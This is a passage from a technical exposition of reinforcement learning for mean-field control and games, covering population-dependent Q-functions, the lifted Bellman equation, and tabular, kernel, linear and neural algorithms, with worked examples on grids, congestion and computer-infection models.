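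Two of their tasks take place on an 11 by 11 grid, one laid out as an open room and the other as four connected rooms. The reward in cell x is −log μ(x), minus a small penalty for moving, so the agents benefit from spreading out. A third task is a version of the earlier beach example, with a bar instead of the ice-cream stall. The measure of success is exploitability, the most a single agent could gain by deviating while all the others keep to the policy. It is zero in equilibrium.

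When the population always started from the same distribution, all the methods did well on the grid, including those without μ. This fits the two-room example, because the policies without μ still took the time step as an input and could serve as timetables. With several starting distributions, the policies without μ failed to converge to an equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of μ by running their algorithm with and without it. On a test set after 200 rounds, including μ reduced exploitability from 163 to 78 and from 160 to 60 in the two grid tasks, and from 62 to 22 on the beach. The benefit is not specific to their algorithm. Including μ also lowered exploitability by 37% to 52% in fictitious play, an older algorithm in which agents respond to the average of all past populations. But an exploitability of 60 is still far from zero, and none of these policies comes close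 to being a master policy in the strict sense.

The result was reversed in the fourth task, a linear-quadratic game. Three algorithms without μ reached an exploitability of 0, while the new algorithm with μ got down only to 8.2 and fictitious play with μ only to 22.8. Wu and colleagues explain that the equilibrium policy hardly depended on μ under the conditions they studied. The additional input was of no use, and the network still had to learn to ignore it.

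The 2025 paper also covers common noise. In one version of the beach task, the bar may close halfway through the episode without the agents knowing in advance. In another task, a current pushes the whole population sideways, as flowing water pushes a school of fish. Here the network receives μ and all the common shocks so far, with zeros for those still to come. This combines the inputs of closed-loop and open-loop policies, which makes sense because the shocks are not independent, since the current keeps the same strength for several steps. The trained agents gathered around the population's mean and let the current carry them, because swimming against it would have taken effort without bringing them closer together.

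All of this assumes that agents know μ. Benjamin and Abate (2026), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, argue that this is unrealistic for agents with a limited range of vision. In their games, agents can estimate μ from what they observe nearby and improve the estimate by exchanging information with their neighbours. They also explain that an agent needs only its own state if the population distribution stays constant and everyone knows it from the start.

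### How to describe the population to a policy

A policy that takes μ as an input needs it as numbers. The simplest form is a histogram, which lists the share of the population in each state. It loses no information if the number of states is finite, and Wu and colleagues use it in their experiments. But an 11-by-11 grid already needs 121 numbers, and a plain list of them does not show which cells are neighbours. Networks designed for images could use that information, but Wu and colleagues did not need them for their tasks.

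Moments, such as the mean and the variance, give a shorter description of the population. In linear-quadratic control problems, the mean is enough for an optimal policy. In other problems, it can leave out information the policy needs. Suppose agents occupy three rooms, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The mean room number is 1 if everyone is in room 1, and also if half the agents are in room 0 and half in room 2. A planner who wants to avoid crowding should treat these two cases very differently.

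A third possibility is to let a neural network learn which summary to use. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) do this for a routing game in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, and note that a similar approach could work for mean-field control. Each agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations through two layers of four junctions. There are 25 pairs of origin and destination and 16 ways through the junctions, so a full description of the population gives the share of agents taking each of 400 routes. But the travel times depend only on how many agents use each of the 56 roads.

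The learner does not know this structure. It receives a sample of agents, with the origin, destination and chosen junctions of each, and has to predict rewards. Averaging these descriptions over the sample before feeding them to a network loses information. Suppose half the agents travel from origin 1 through junction 1 and half from origin 2 through junction 2, and then everyone takes the same road. If the two groups swap junctions, all the averages stay the same, but the traffic moves to different roads.

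Makkar and colleagues reverse the order: their network converts each agent's description into a list of numbers before taking the average. One of these numbers could be 1 for agents who use the road from origin 1 to junction 1 and 0 for everyone else, so its average would be the traffic on that road. With the same number of parameters and the same training budget, this method predicted rewards better than methods that did not exploit the structure and led to policies closer to equilibrium. With a lot of data, it came close to models that received the true traffic on every road.

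In that game, each agent makes only one decision. When agents act over several steps, a summary that predicts the current reward may not be enough to choose an action. Suppose three rooms lie in a row and only crowding in room 0 affects the reward. If we know only that 20% of the agents are in room 0, we can't tell whether the other 80% are next door and could come in at the next step, or are two rooms away. Makkar and colleagues prove a related result, that the same action in the same state can have different values in two populations that have the same summary now but follow different policies, because the populations develop differently afterwards.

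## Why ordinary Q-learning fails, and the Q-function that works

Ordinary Q-learning stores one value for each state x and action a, regardless of the population distribution μ. If the reward for taking a in x depends on μ, a single value can't be right for every μ. In *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning*, Gu and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a very small example, then derive a Q-function that avoids it by treating μ as the state and a decision rule h as the action.

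### Two states and three starting populations

Each agent is in state 0 or state 1. Action 0 means staying there. Action 1 is an attempt to move to the other state, which succeeds with probability λ₀ = 0.5 from state 0 and λ₁ = 0.8 from state 1. In each step, an agent in state x receives the reward

x − (mean of x)² − λ W₁(μ, B)

The mean of x is the share of agents in state 1. B is the target distribution, with a share p = 0.6 of agents in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much of the population would have to move, and how far, to turn μ into B. Gu and colleagues compute it here as twice the gap between the share in state 1 and its target of 0.4. They set λ = 10, so each percentage point off target lowers every agent's reward by 0.2.

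Each agent prefers state 1, where the reward is higher by 1, but a planner wants the population on target, where the average reward reaches its maximum of 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24.

Gu and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on this example from three starting populations, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. All entries started at zero, and the learning rate for a pair (x, a) was 1/(n + 1), where n counts the visits to that pair. After 10,000 steps, the tables were different:

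| Share in state 0 at the start | Q(0, 0) | Q(0, 1) | Q(1, 0) | Q(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.41 | −4.41 | −3.24 | −3.58 |
| 50% | −4.56 | −4.36 | −3.45 | −3.45 |
| 99% | −4.87 | −4.69 | −3.78 | −3.78 |

The underlying problem is that the same action in the same state earns different rewards in different populations. An agent that stays in state 0 receives −0.16 if the population is on target, −2.25 if half the agents are in each state, and −12.78 if only 1% are in state 0. Since the agent's next state is 0 in all three cases, Bellman's equation for this entry is

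Q(0, 0) = reward + γ max Q(0, a′)

Between the first two populations, the reward differs by 2.09 while everything else in the equation stays the same. No value of Q(0, 0) can satisfy both versions, so no table of Q(x, a) solves the equation for every μ, however long the training. (If μ always sits at the limiting distribution of the policy, a modified Q-function of x and a does satisfy a Bellman equation, as in *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023).)

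### What the tables prove

The three tables are weaker evidence than this argument because they come from a finite run with a shrinking learning rate. With γ = 0.5 and a rate of 1/(n + 1), early errors fade only as 1/√n. In the simplest case of one state and one action, about 2% of an early error remains after 2,500 visits. The first rewards in these runs range from about −1 to −13, depending on the starting population and the agent's state. An early error of 10 would therefore still shift an entry by about 0.2 at the end of the run, while the largest difference within any column of the table is 0.54.

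Gu and colleagues also don't state how the agents chose their actions during training, which makes a large difference. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to try to move. The gap between any two starting populations then shrinks by 65% per step and is practically gone after ten steps. From then on, the environment is fixed, so by Watkins and Dayan's theorem all three runs would eventually converge to the same table.

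But the policy from that table would perform very badly. In any fixed population, an agent does best by trying to leave state 0 and staying in state 1, because the reward in state 1 is always 1 higher. If all agents do this, they all end up in state 1, and the average reward falls to 1 − 1 − 12 = −12 per step. So even if Q-learning converges to the same table from every start, the resulting policy can be far from the planner's optimum.

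### Plans that stop being optimal

Bellman's equation splits a problem into the next step and everything after it. This works only if the problem is time-consistent, meaning that a plan that is optimal today is still optimal for the remaining steps when the problem is solved again tomorrow. Mean-field control is generally time-inconsistent when the state is only the agent's own x.

One example is the mean-variance investor from earlier, who maximises the mean of final wealth minus 0.1 times its variance. Suppose a coin toss sets the investor's wealth to 10 or 30, and the investor may then give some away.

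Without a gift, the mean is 20 and the variance is 100, for a value of 10. If the investor plans to give away 10 after winning, the final wealth is 10 or 20, so the mean is 15 and the variance is 25. The value rises to 12.5, the best possible. But after a win, the wealth of 30 is certain, so an investor who solves the problem again from x = 30 has no variance to reduce and keeps the money.

Now let the state be the distribution μ, with probability 1/2 on each of 10 and 30. After the toss, we choose how much to give away at each level of wealth to maximise the mean minus 0.1 times the variance of the resulting distribution. The best choice is still to give away 10 at a wealth of 30, as planned.

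This enlarged state is natural for a population. After the toss, half the agents have 10 and half have 30, and a planner who dislikes inequality can still see both groups. It is stranger for a single investor, who must keep taking into account an outcome that did not happen.

Laurière and Pironneau (2014) and Pham and Wei (2016) had already restored time consistency by enlarging the state in this way, for problems that have a deadline and involve no learning. Gu and colleagues extended the idea to learning without a deadline and to randomised decision rules, which agents need for exploration.

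### The lifted problem and its equation

With μ as the state, the problem becomes a Markov decision process for the whole population. The planner observes μ and chooses a decision rule h. The population receives the average reward r(μ, h) and moves to the distribution Φ(μ, h). This lifted problem has fixed reward and transition functions.

The Q-function of the lifted problem is the integrated Q-function, or IQ function. Q(μ, h) is the total discounted reward per agent if the population starts at μ, uses h in the first step and follows an optimal policy afterwards.

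First, let v(μ) be the highest total reward that any policy can achieve from μ. The first step earns r(μ, h) and leads to Φ(μ, h). What follows is worth at most v(Φ(μ, h)), discounted by one step, so

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ v(Φ(μ, h))

Second, every policy begins with some decision rule h, and no continuation can raise its total above Q(μ, h). Conversely, the planner can choose any h first and then get as close to Q(μ, h) as desired. It follows that

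v(μ) = sup Q(μ, h)

where the supremum runs over all decision rules h. (A supremum is the same as a maximum if a best rule exists. There are infinitely many rules, so this isn't automatic.)

Third, applying the second equation at Φ(μ, h) and substituting it into the first gives

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ sup Q(Φ(μ, h), h′)

where h′ is the rule for the next step. This is Bellman's equation with populations in place of agents. It still holds if the rewards and transitions also depend on the share of agents taking each action, as in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* by Gu and colleagues, because μ and h determine that share.

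If rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution. When two bounded functions q₁ and q₂ whose largest difference is D are substituted into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γD. The reward r(μ, h) is the same for both and cancels. The two suprema differ by at most D, since neither function exceeds the other by more than D anywhere, and both are multiplied by γ. If both functions solve the equation, the substitution leaves them unchanged, so D ≤ γD. Because γ is less than 1, D must be zero.

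By the same argument, repeated substitution converges to the IQ function from any bounded starting guess. If every μ has a rule that achieves the supremum, choosing that rule at each μ is an optimal policy.

In the two-state example, the optimal rule has agents try to move with probability 0.8 in state 0 and 0.75 in state 1. An agent in state 0 then stays there with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and an agent in state 1 moves there with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the population reaches its target in one step from any start. The rule is the same for every μ because moving is free here, unlike in the two-room example, but its value still depends on μ. The best possible total is 0.48 if the population starts on target, −1.51 if half the agents start in each state, and −11.55 if only 1% start in state 0.

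With common noise, the last term of the equation becomes the expectation, over the shocks, of the supremum. Carmona, Laurière and Tan (2019) derived this version informally in *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, and Carmona and Laurière later treated it rigorously, including the contraction argument. They take the action to be the joint distribution of states and actions instead of h. This is equivalent, because μ and h determine the joint distribution, which in turn determines h in every state that contains any agents.

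### Why one action is not enough

A smaller fix would be to add μ to the ordinary table and learn Q(x, a, μ). This gives the correct reward for the current step but still doesn't determine the next population. Suppose half the agents are in each state and one agent in state 0 stays there. This fixes x, a and μ, but the average reward in the next step is −1.75 if all the others stay too and 0.24 if they follow the optimal rule.

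The next distribution depends on what agents do in every state, including states that a given agent is not in, so the Q-function must take the whole decision rule as an input. The following table lists Q(μ, h) for five rules when half the agents start in each state, with λ = 10 and γ = 0.5. The average reward in the first step is −1.75 in every row, so the differences in Q come entirely from where the population goes next.

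| Decision rule h | Next share in state 1 | Q(μ, h) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 0.50 | −2.51 |
| Only agents in state 0 try to move | 0.75 | −5.04 |
| Only agents in state 1 try to move | 0.10 | −4.59 |
| Everyone tries to move | 0.35 | −2.02 |
| Agents try to move with probability 0.8 in state 0 and 0.75 in state 1 | 0.40 | −1.51 |

The second rule is the best response to any fixed population, and here it has the lowest value of the five.

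Only the first four rules are deterministic, and none of them reaches the target from this start. Carmona, Laurière and Tan restrict their lifted problem to deterministic rules, which assign a single action to each state. This makes the set of rules finite, which is convenient for a table. In this example, however, the restriction lowers the best achievable value of the first decision from −1.51 to −2.02, even if the agents may randomise in all later steps.

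### Ordinary Q-learning as a special case

If neither the rewards nor the transitions depend on μ, the IQ function is an average of ordinary Q-values:

Q(μ, h) = Σ μ(x) h(a | x) Q(x, a)

To prove this, Gu and colleagues show that the right-hand side satisfies the lifted Bellman equation. Without interaction, each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. The best next rule h′ gives every agent the action with the highest Q(x′, a′) in its new state x′. The supremum over rules therefore becomes an average of ordinary maxima, and the lifted equation becomes an average of ordinary Bellman equations. Since the lifted equation has only one bounded solution, the right-hand side must be the IQ function.

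In the column of three cells from the first section, moving down has a value of 0.81 from the top cell and 0.9 from the middle one. If half the population is in each of these two cells and everyone moves down, the IQ function equals 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.855.

With interaction, the IQ function is generally not an average of this kind. In the two-state example, suppose half the agents are in each state and each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to try to move. This rule is an equal mixture of "everyone stays" and "everyone tries to move", so an average would give it a value of −2.26, halfway between their values of −2.51 and −2.02. Its actual value is −1.76, because it brings the share of agents in state 1 to 0.425 at the next step, closer to the target than either rule does.

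In *Continuous time q-learning for mean-field control problems*, Wei and Yu (2023) attribute the lack of a Q-function for single actions to this nonlinearity in h. They also show that the difficulty partly disappears in continuous time. Over a very short interval, the population can change only a little, and the effects of small changes are additive. The rate at which a decision rule changes the total reward is then an average over states and actions, apart from a bonus for randomising. They call the function being averaged the essential q-function. It depends on a single action a, but also on x, μ and time.

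For a single agent, such a bonus leads to an explicit formula for the optimal policy in terms of the Q-values. This formula no longer holds in discrete-time mean-field control, but in continuous time a similar one holds for the essential q-function. That function is harder to learn than its single-agent counterpart, because Wei and Yu's method needs data from many policies close to the current one, while a single agent can in principle learn from data produced by any one suitable policy.

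### The example with the IQ function

Gu and colleagues also ran Q-learning with the IQ function on the two-state example, with λ = 5 instead of 10. They described the population by the share in state 0, and the decision rule by the probability of staying in each state. Each of these three numbers ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, giving 9,261 combinations. A population simulator supplied the average reward and the next distribution for each combination, and the algorithm rounded the next distribution to the nearest grid value.

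Every iteration updated the whole table with a learning rate of 0.4. Gu and colleagues measured the error as the average gap, over all 21 starting distributions, between the table's values for the optimal rule and the true optimal values. The error levelled off after about 15 iterations and varied very little across 20 runs from random initial tables. This fits the contraction argument. Apart from rounding, each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so at most 3.5% of the initial error remains after 15 iterations.

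So a single table gave nearly correct values for every starting population on the grid. But the test was easy, because the simulator had no randomness and the optimal rule happened to be on the grid. The result also can't be compared directly with the earlier run of ordinary Q-learning, which used a different λ and a different measure of success. The main reason to believe the method works is the contraction argument, which doesn't depend on these choices.

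Even here, the grid was too coarse to single out the optimal rule. Any rule that puts between 57.5% and 62.5% of the agents in state 0 counts as reaching the target of 60%, so many neighbouring rules had the same value. A finer grid would separate them, but the table grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

In a second experiment, firms sell the same product. Each firm supplies between 0 and 4 units and earns the price minus a production cost of 1 on every unit. The price tends to rise when average supply is below demand, which averages 2 units per firm, and to fall when supply is above it. In the planner's solution, firms supply less when the price is low, so the price can recover. They supply 0.4 units on average at a price of 0, about 2 at prices of 10 and 11, and 3.1 at a price of 19.

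Gu and colleagues also trained selfish firms with an algorithm for mean-field games. These firms supplied more than 2 units on average at every price, which tends to push the price down. Over 1,000 rounds, the planner's policy earned about ten times as much as theirs. The planner is in effect a cartel, since its reward counts the firms' profits but not the higher prices that customers pay. The tenfold gap also doesn't isolate the effect of selfishness, because the selfish firms chose their supply partly at random instead of always playing a best response.

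## Learning values over distributions: algorithms and their costs

Even if each agent has only a few states, the population distribution μ can take infinitely many values, and so can the decision rule h. Storing Q(μ, h) in a table therefore requires a finite grid of distributions and rules. The alternative is to fit a formula or a neural network to Q. Either way, the learner must test decision rules on a whole population, usually in a simulator, and some methods require much more of that simulator than others.

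### The size of the table

Suppose there are d states and every share is a multiple of 1/m. A distribution then amounts to m equal portions handed out among d states. We can write it as a row of m portions with d − 1 dividers between the states, so the number of distributions is the number of ways to place the dividers:

C(m + d − 1, d − 1)

The following table uses two actions per state and m = 20, so shares come in steps of 5%. For randomised rules, the probabilities also come in steps of 5%.

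| States | Distributions | Table entries, deterministic rules | Table entries, randomised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 84 | 9,261 |
| 4 | 1,771 | 28,336 | 344 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 10 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 |

A table of 344 million numbers fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but the last table is too large for any computer. A finer grid also makes the table much larger. With four states and randomised rules, halving both step sizes multiplies the number of entries by about 100.

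Carmona and Laurière note that a grid with steps of 1/N contains exactly the distributions that N agents can form. Twenty agents with four states each have over a trillion joint states but can form only 1,771 distributions.

### Tabular Q-learning with rounding

Carmona and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*. The simulator takes a distribution μ from the grid and a rule h, and returns the average reward and the next distribution. The algorithm rounds that distribution to the nearest grid point μ′ and makes the usual update:

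Q(μ, h) ← Q(μ, h) + η [ r(μ, h) + γ max Q(μ′, h′) − Q(μ, h) ]

The 2019 version allows only deterministic rules. Carmona and Laurière also treat randomised rules, with a second grid for the action probabilities. They prove that after enough updates, with high probability, every entry of the table differs from the true value by at most

ε + C (ε₁ + ε₂)

Here ε is the learning error, which more updates can make as small as desired. ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far a distribution or a set of action probabilities can be from the nearest grid point. C depends on the model. Only a finer grid reduces the second term.

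In the small computer network from earlier, where the infected share i describes the whole population, rounding can stop the population before it reaches its limit. If half the healthy computers defend themselves in every step, the infected share tends to 0.6 from any positive start. But on a grid with a spacing of 0.05, a share of 0.55 grows to 0.564 and is rounded back to 0.55 every time. A share of 0.65 falls to 0.634 and is likewise rounded back to 0.65. Shorter time steps make this worse, because the population moves less per step while the grid spacing stays the same.

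The proof also needs conditions on the model and the data. Similar distributions must have similar values, which is guaranteed if γL < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can widen a gap between two distributions or between two rules. In the small network, a tiny outbreak grows by a factor of up to 1.8 per step if no computer defends itself, so this condition requires γ < 0.56. For a larger γ, the values may still vary smoothly, for example because the planner can stop outbreaks early, but that would need a separate proof.

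The algorithm must also keep returning to every pair of distribution and rule. This is easy with a simulator that can start from any distribution, because the learner can loop through the table. Learning from one continuing population is harder. Once the small network is free of infection, it stays that way, and the learner gets no more data about outbreaks, however randomly it chooses its rules.

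Even with an ideal simulator, the number of updates needed for the guarantee grows at least as fast as the table's size to the power 4.3. For the four-state table, which has 28,336 entries, that is more than 10^19 updates. This is a worst-case bound, and in practice the method can work with far fewer.

### The cybersecurity model

Carmona and Laurière tested the tabular method on their four-state network of defended and undefended computers. In each state, the planner either keeps the current level of protection or orders a switch, which takes effect at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. The other rates and costs are listed below, where i is the total infected share.

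| | Defended | Undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of infection by the hacker | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Rate of infection by other computers | 0.4 i | 0.3 i |
| Rate of recovery | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cost of protection | 0.3 | 0 |
| Penalty while infected | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They used time steps of 0.2 and shares in steps of 1/30, which gives 5,456 distributions. With 16 deterministic rules, the table had 87,296 entries. They compared three ways of training:

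- The first updated every entry in every round and used the exact average over common shocks.
- The second updated one entry per distribution in every round, for a rule that was usually the best so far and sometimes random. It used a single simulated transition each time.
- The third followed simulated trajectories and updated only the entries it came across.

All three steered the network towards the same long-run state from four different starting distributions, and did so again when the strength of the hacker's attacks varied at random. Their paths differed slightly from the reference solution, and Carmona and Laurière attribute the difference to the grid. This is plausible because only about 15% of the computers told to switch do so in one time step. If a group containing 5% of all computers is told to switch, less than 1% of the population moves. Half a grid step is 1.7%, so rounding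 can erase the effect of switching.

The model is an easier test than it seems, because protection isn't worth its cost at these rates. Defended computers catch infections faster than undefended ones. Their only advantage is that their chance of recovering from an infection is about 2 percentage points higher per step. With the discount factor of 0.25 used here, that is worth at most about 0.01, while protection costs 0.3. The infected share settles at 43.8% if all computers stay undefended and at 45.9% if all stay defended. The best policy is therefore to switch protection off wherever it is on, whatever μ is.

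A selfish owner of a single computer would do the same, so the planner's optimum and the equilibrium coincide. The experiment can show whether a method learns reasonable values at thousands of distributions, but not whether a policy gains anything by reacting to μ, or whether the method finds the planner's solution when the selfish one is different.

### Averaging over neighbours: MFC-K-Q

In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu and colleagues replace rounding with a weighted average over nearby grid points. A function called a kernel sets the weights, hence the algorithm's name, MFC-K-Q. In the small network, the infected share of 0.564 lies between the grid points 0.55 and 0.60. A triangular kernel gives them weights of about 0.72 and 0.28, so the slight increase in infections still affects the estimated value.

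The algorithm first collects data while the population follows an exploration policy. For each grid point, it averages the rewards and next distributions from all samples within distance ε of that point. It keeps collecting data until every grid point has at least one such sample. Then it solves Bellman's equation on these data by repeated sweeps, without further simulation.

Without common noise, the lifted problem is deterministic, so trying the same rule at the same distribution always gives the same result and one sample per grid point is enough. MFC-K-Q can therefore use a learning rate of 1, and the data it needs is roughly proportional to the time it takes to visit every grid point once. The bound for the 2019 method raises that time to a power greater than 4, but it also covers common noise, which MFC-K-Q does not.

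The error of the resulting Q-function is at most proportional to ε. The proof requires γ(2L + 1) < 1, where L now measures how strongly the population distribution affects an individual agent's transition probabilities. In the small computer network L is 1, so γ must be below 1/3. If γ is 0.9, L must be below about 0.06. The theorem therefore covers weak interactions or planners that discount the future heavily. The bound on exploration time also requires that the planner can steer the population from any distribution to near any other, which is impossible in the small network once the infection has died out.

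The method's main advantage is that the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of agents N. It does depend heavily on the numbers of states and actions, since the grid is as large as in the tabular method. The algorithm needs a sample near every grid point, and with four states and two actions the number of grid points grows like (1/ε)^7. Gu and colleagues' statement that a number of samples proportional to log(1/ε) is enough therefore can't be right.

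### The congestion experiment

Gu and colleagues tested MFC-K-Q on senders that share a communication link. Each sender has a queue of packets and decides how many to send in each round. The link can carry 0.4 packets per sender. If the average sending rate F exceeds this capacity, each sender's transmission fails with probability (F − 0.4)/F, and the lost packets return to the queue. A sender whose queue is empty receives a random number of new packets. The reward is 30 times throughput, minus 10 times squared latency, minus 50 times loss.

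If every sender transmits one packet, 60% of the packets are lost. If each transmits one packet with probability 0.4, the link carries as much traffic, and in an infinite population no packets are lost. A good policy therefore has to randomise, at least when all queues are the same.

The algorithm learned by querying a simulator of the infinite population once at each point of a grid with steps of 0.1. Gu and colleagues then gave the learned policy to groups of 5 to 100 senders, using the actual distribution of the senders' queues as μ. They averaged the discounted rewards (γ = 0.5) over 500 runs of 30 rounds, each from a random start.

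For N above 40, MFC-K-Q did better than three other algorithms: Deep PPQ, PCC-VIVACE and the 2019 tabular method. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious threshold, N above 50, for its advantage over multi-agent methods. Deep PPQ, a multi-agent method based on deep learning, did best for N below 35, but its performance declined as the number of senders grew. PCC-VIVACE, in which each sender decides for itself, did worst.

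This comparison somewhat favours MFC-K-Q, because real senders have no simulator that can start from any distribution of queues. A cleaner test changed only how the algorithm estimated values between grid points. For N of 65 or more, the average reward was 1.4 with the triangular kernel, 1.2 with the average of the three nearest grid points, and 1.07 with rounding to the nearest point, almost a quarter less than with the triangular kernel. A kernel that gave all nearby points the same weight also did worse than the triangular one.

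### Fitting a linear model

A grid over distributions is wasteful if μ affects the agents in a simple way. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, make use of this by fitting the rewards and transition probabilities, from which one can then compute a policy. For each state x and action a, they approximate both by weighted sums of known functions φ₁(μ), φ₂(μ), …, called features:

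r(x, a, μ) ≈ Σ θⱼ(x, a) φⱼ(μ)

p(x′ | x, a, μ) ≈ Σ wⱼ(x′ | x, a) φⱼ(μ)

The sums run over the features j, and the learner estimates the weights θⱼ and wⱼ by least squares.

The cybersecurity model suits this method well. Over a short time step, the infection probabilities are linear in the infected share i, so the constant 1 and i itself are enough as features. The transition probabilities then need 64 weights, compared with 87,296 entries in the table. The congestion model suits the method less well because the probability of loss is zero up to a sending rate of 0.4 and then curves upwards to 0.6 at a rate of 1, which no straight line can match.

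The method doesn't need a simulator that can start anywhere. In the simplest setting, a coordinator watches an infinite population and sees every agent's state, action, reward and next state. From a single time step, the coordinator can learn the exact transition probabilities at the current μ for every state and action that occurs. In another setting, each agent learns alone from its own transitions but still observes μ. Bayraktar and Kara also treat teams with finitely many agents.

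In all these settings, the data must include enough different distributions. Independent exploration by each agent isn't enough, because the population flow remains deterministic and may settle at one distribution, where the agents learn nothing more about the effect of μ. Bayraktar and Kara therefore use a shared random signal to choose the exploration policy for all agents, so that the population distribution keeps changing.

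Least squares makes the fitted model's error small on average over the distributions in the data. A policy computed from that model may lead the population to other distributions, where the model could be badly wrong. Bayraktar and Kara therefore also bound the largest error over all distributions, and use this to bound how much reward the policy can lose. Solving the lifted problem for the fitted model can still take a large computation, but it requires no more data.

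Agents that learn separately can also fail to coordinate. In one of Bayraktar and Kara's examples, each agent chooses between two states, and the planner values an even split and everyone being in state 0 equally. If half the agents follow a policy that is optimal for the even split and the other half follow one that is optimal for state 0, 75% of the population ends up in state 0. Everyone then incurs a penalty of 0.25 in every step, although each agent has learned an optimal policy.

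### Neural networks that take μ as input

A neural network can represent the IQ function without a grid or hand-picked features. Carmona and colleagues use DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, as do Carmona and Laurière. It trains an actor network, which maps μ to a decision rule h, and a critic network, which estimates Q(μ, h).

Suppose the population moves from μ to μ′ under the rule h, with average reward r. The critic adjusts its estimate of Q(μ, h) towards

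r + γ Q(μ′, h′)

where h′ is the rule that the actor proposes for μ′. This replaces the maximum over all rules, which would be a difficult search in itself. The actor then changes its weights so that the critic assigns a higher value to its proposals. For exploration, the algorithm adds random noise to h, so the whole population tries out the altered rule.

DDPG stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. Old transitions remain valid because the lifted problem has fixed reward and transition functions. The simulator only has to produce trajectories from a range of starting distributions.

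In the 2019 experiment on the cybersecurity model, the learned policy brought the computers to the same distribution from three different starts. In that distribution, which agrees with the known solution, 43.76% of the computers were undefended and infected, and the rest were undefended and susceptible. In their later experiment, Carmona and Laurière trained small neural networks, with about 2,700 weights in total, for 500 episodes. The paths came closer to the reference solution than those of the tabular methods. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the later experiment used time steps half as long and let actions take any value between 0 and 1.

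The second example in the monograph is far too large for a table. Agents occupy 11 positions in a row and can move left, move right or stay. Each move incurs a penalty of 1, and the whole population incurs a further penalty for deviating from a bell-shaped target distribution. Even if the share of agents at each position is limited to multiples of 5% and only deterministic rules are allowed, a table would need over 5 trillion entries. Deterministic rules would also fail to reach the target from most starting distributions, because agents at the same position often need to take different actions.

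After 3,000 episodes, the learned policy brought the population very close to the target from four initial distributions used for testing. In another version, a common shock moved everyone one position left or right in about one step out of ten, and the final distributions were slightly off target. Unlike the cybersecurity model, this example requires a policy that reacts to μ, so it is better evidence that the method works. But there is no proof that DDPG converges in such problems, and the monograph gives no exact optimum for comparison.

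### When time is continuous

All these methods assume a fixed time step, but in many applications, such as finance, the population changes continuously. Shorter steps might give better results, but they make Q-learning harder. The shorter the step, the less it matters which rule the population uses during it, so the values Q(μ, h) of all the rules move closer together until estimation errors hide the differences.

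Continuous-time q-learning avoids this by learning the rate at which a rule h loses value. If the population starts at μ, uses h for a short time Δt and then follows an optimal policy, its total falls short of the best possible total v(μ) by v(μ) − Q(μ, h), which is roughly proportional to Δt. Dividing this shortfall by Δt gives a number that still distinguishes between rules as Δt shrinks.

Wei and Yu showed that, without common noise, this rate is an average over states and single actions, apart from a bonus for randomising. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (April 2026) shows that this no longer holds if the agents' actions affect how strongly a common shock hits them. Suppose each investor in a large population is either fully exposed to a market shock or not exposed. If a share q is exposed, the shock moves the population's average wealth by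 q times its size, so the variance of the average is proportional to q². When half the investors are exposed, the variance is therefore a quarter of its value under full exposure, whereas averaging over the two actions would give half.

Over a short time Δt, a steady drift moves the population by an amount proportional to Δt, so its squared effect is negligible. But a Brownian shock has a typical size proportional to √Δt, so its squared effect is proportional to Δt and remains.

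This makes each policy improvement harder to compute. The explicit formula from the case without common noise no longer applies, and the improved policy now appears on both sides of its own equation, so the planner has to solve a fixed-point problem for each improvement. An optimal policy must also be its own improvement, which the paper calls a two-layer fixed point. Under a concavity condition, the paper proves that each of these equations has exactly one solution and that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

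Real agents can only draw new random actions at separate moments. The paper proves that the value of a policy sampled this way converges to its continuous-time value as the intervals between draws shrink. The researchers leave the learning algorithm to a companion paper. In their set-up, the planner observes the population's distribution and the agents' rewards and learns from them, but doesn't choose where the population starts. For linear-quadratic models, they find an explicit optimal policy in which each agent draws its action from a normal distribution. Researchers often assume policies of this form for convenience, and the assumption is correct for these models.

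## Why the ordinary policy gradient misses part of the effect

When a whole population shares a policy, REINFORCE estimates only part of the gradient, and following that part can make everyone worse off.

In the two-road example, the average cost is (1 − θ) × 1 + θ × θ when a share θ of the drivers takes road B. Its derivative, 2θ − 1, is the sum of two rates. Let m be the share of other drivers on B. A driver who takes B with probability θ then has an expected cost of (1 − θ) + θm. If θ changes while m stays fixed, this cost changes at the rate m − 1, which equals θ − 1 when all drivers use the same policy. If m changes while the driver's own probability stays fixed, the cost changes at the rate θ.

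REINFORCE estimates only θ − 1. The score of taking B is 1/θ and the score of taking A is −1/(1 − θ), so the average of cost times score is

θ × θ × 1/θ − (1 − θ) × 1 × 1/(1 − θ) = θ − 1

This gradient, θ − 1, is negative for every θ below 1, so the algorithm keeps raising θ to lower the cost. With a learning rate of 0.1, a population that starts at the planner's optimum of θ = 1/2 has 94% of its drivers on B after 20 updates, and the average cost has risen from 0.75 to 0.94. In the limit everyone takes B, which is the equilibrium. The gradient is the exact derivative of (1 − θ) + θ²/2, the function that the equilibrium minimises.

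### The general formula

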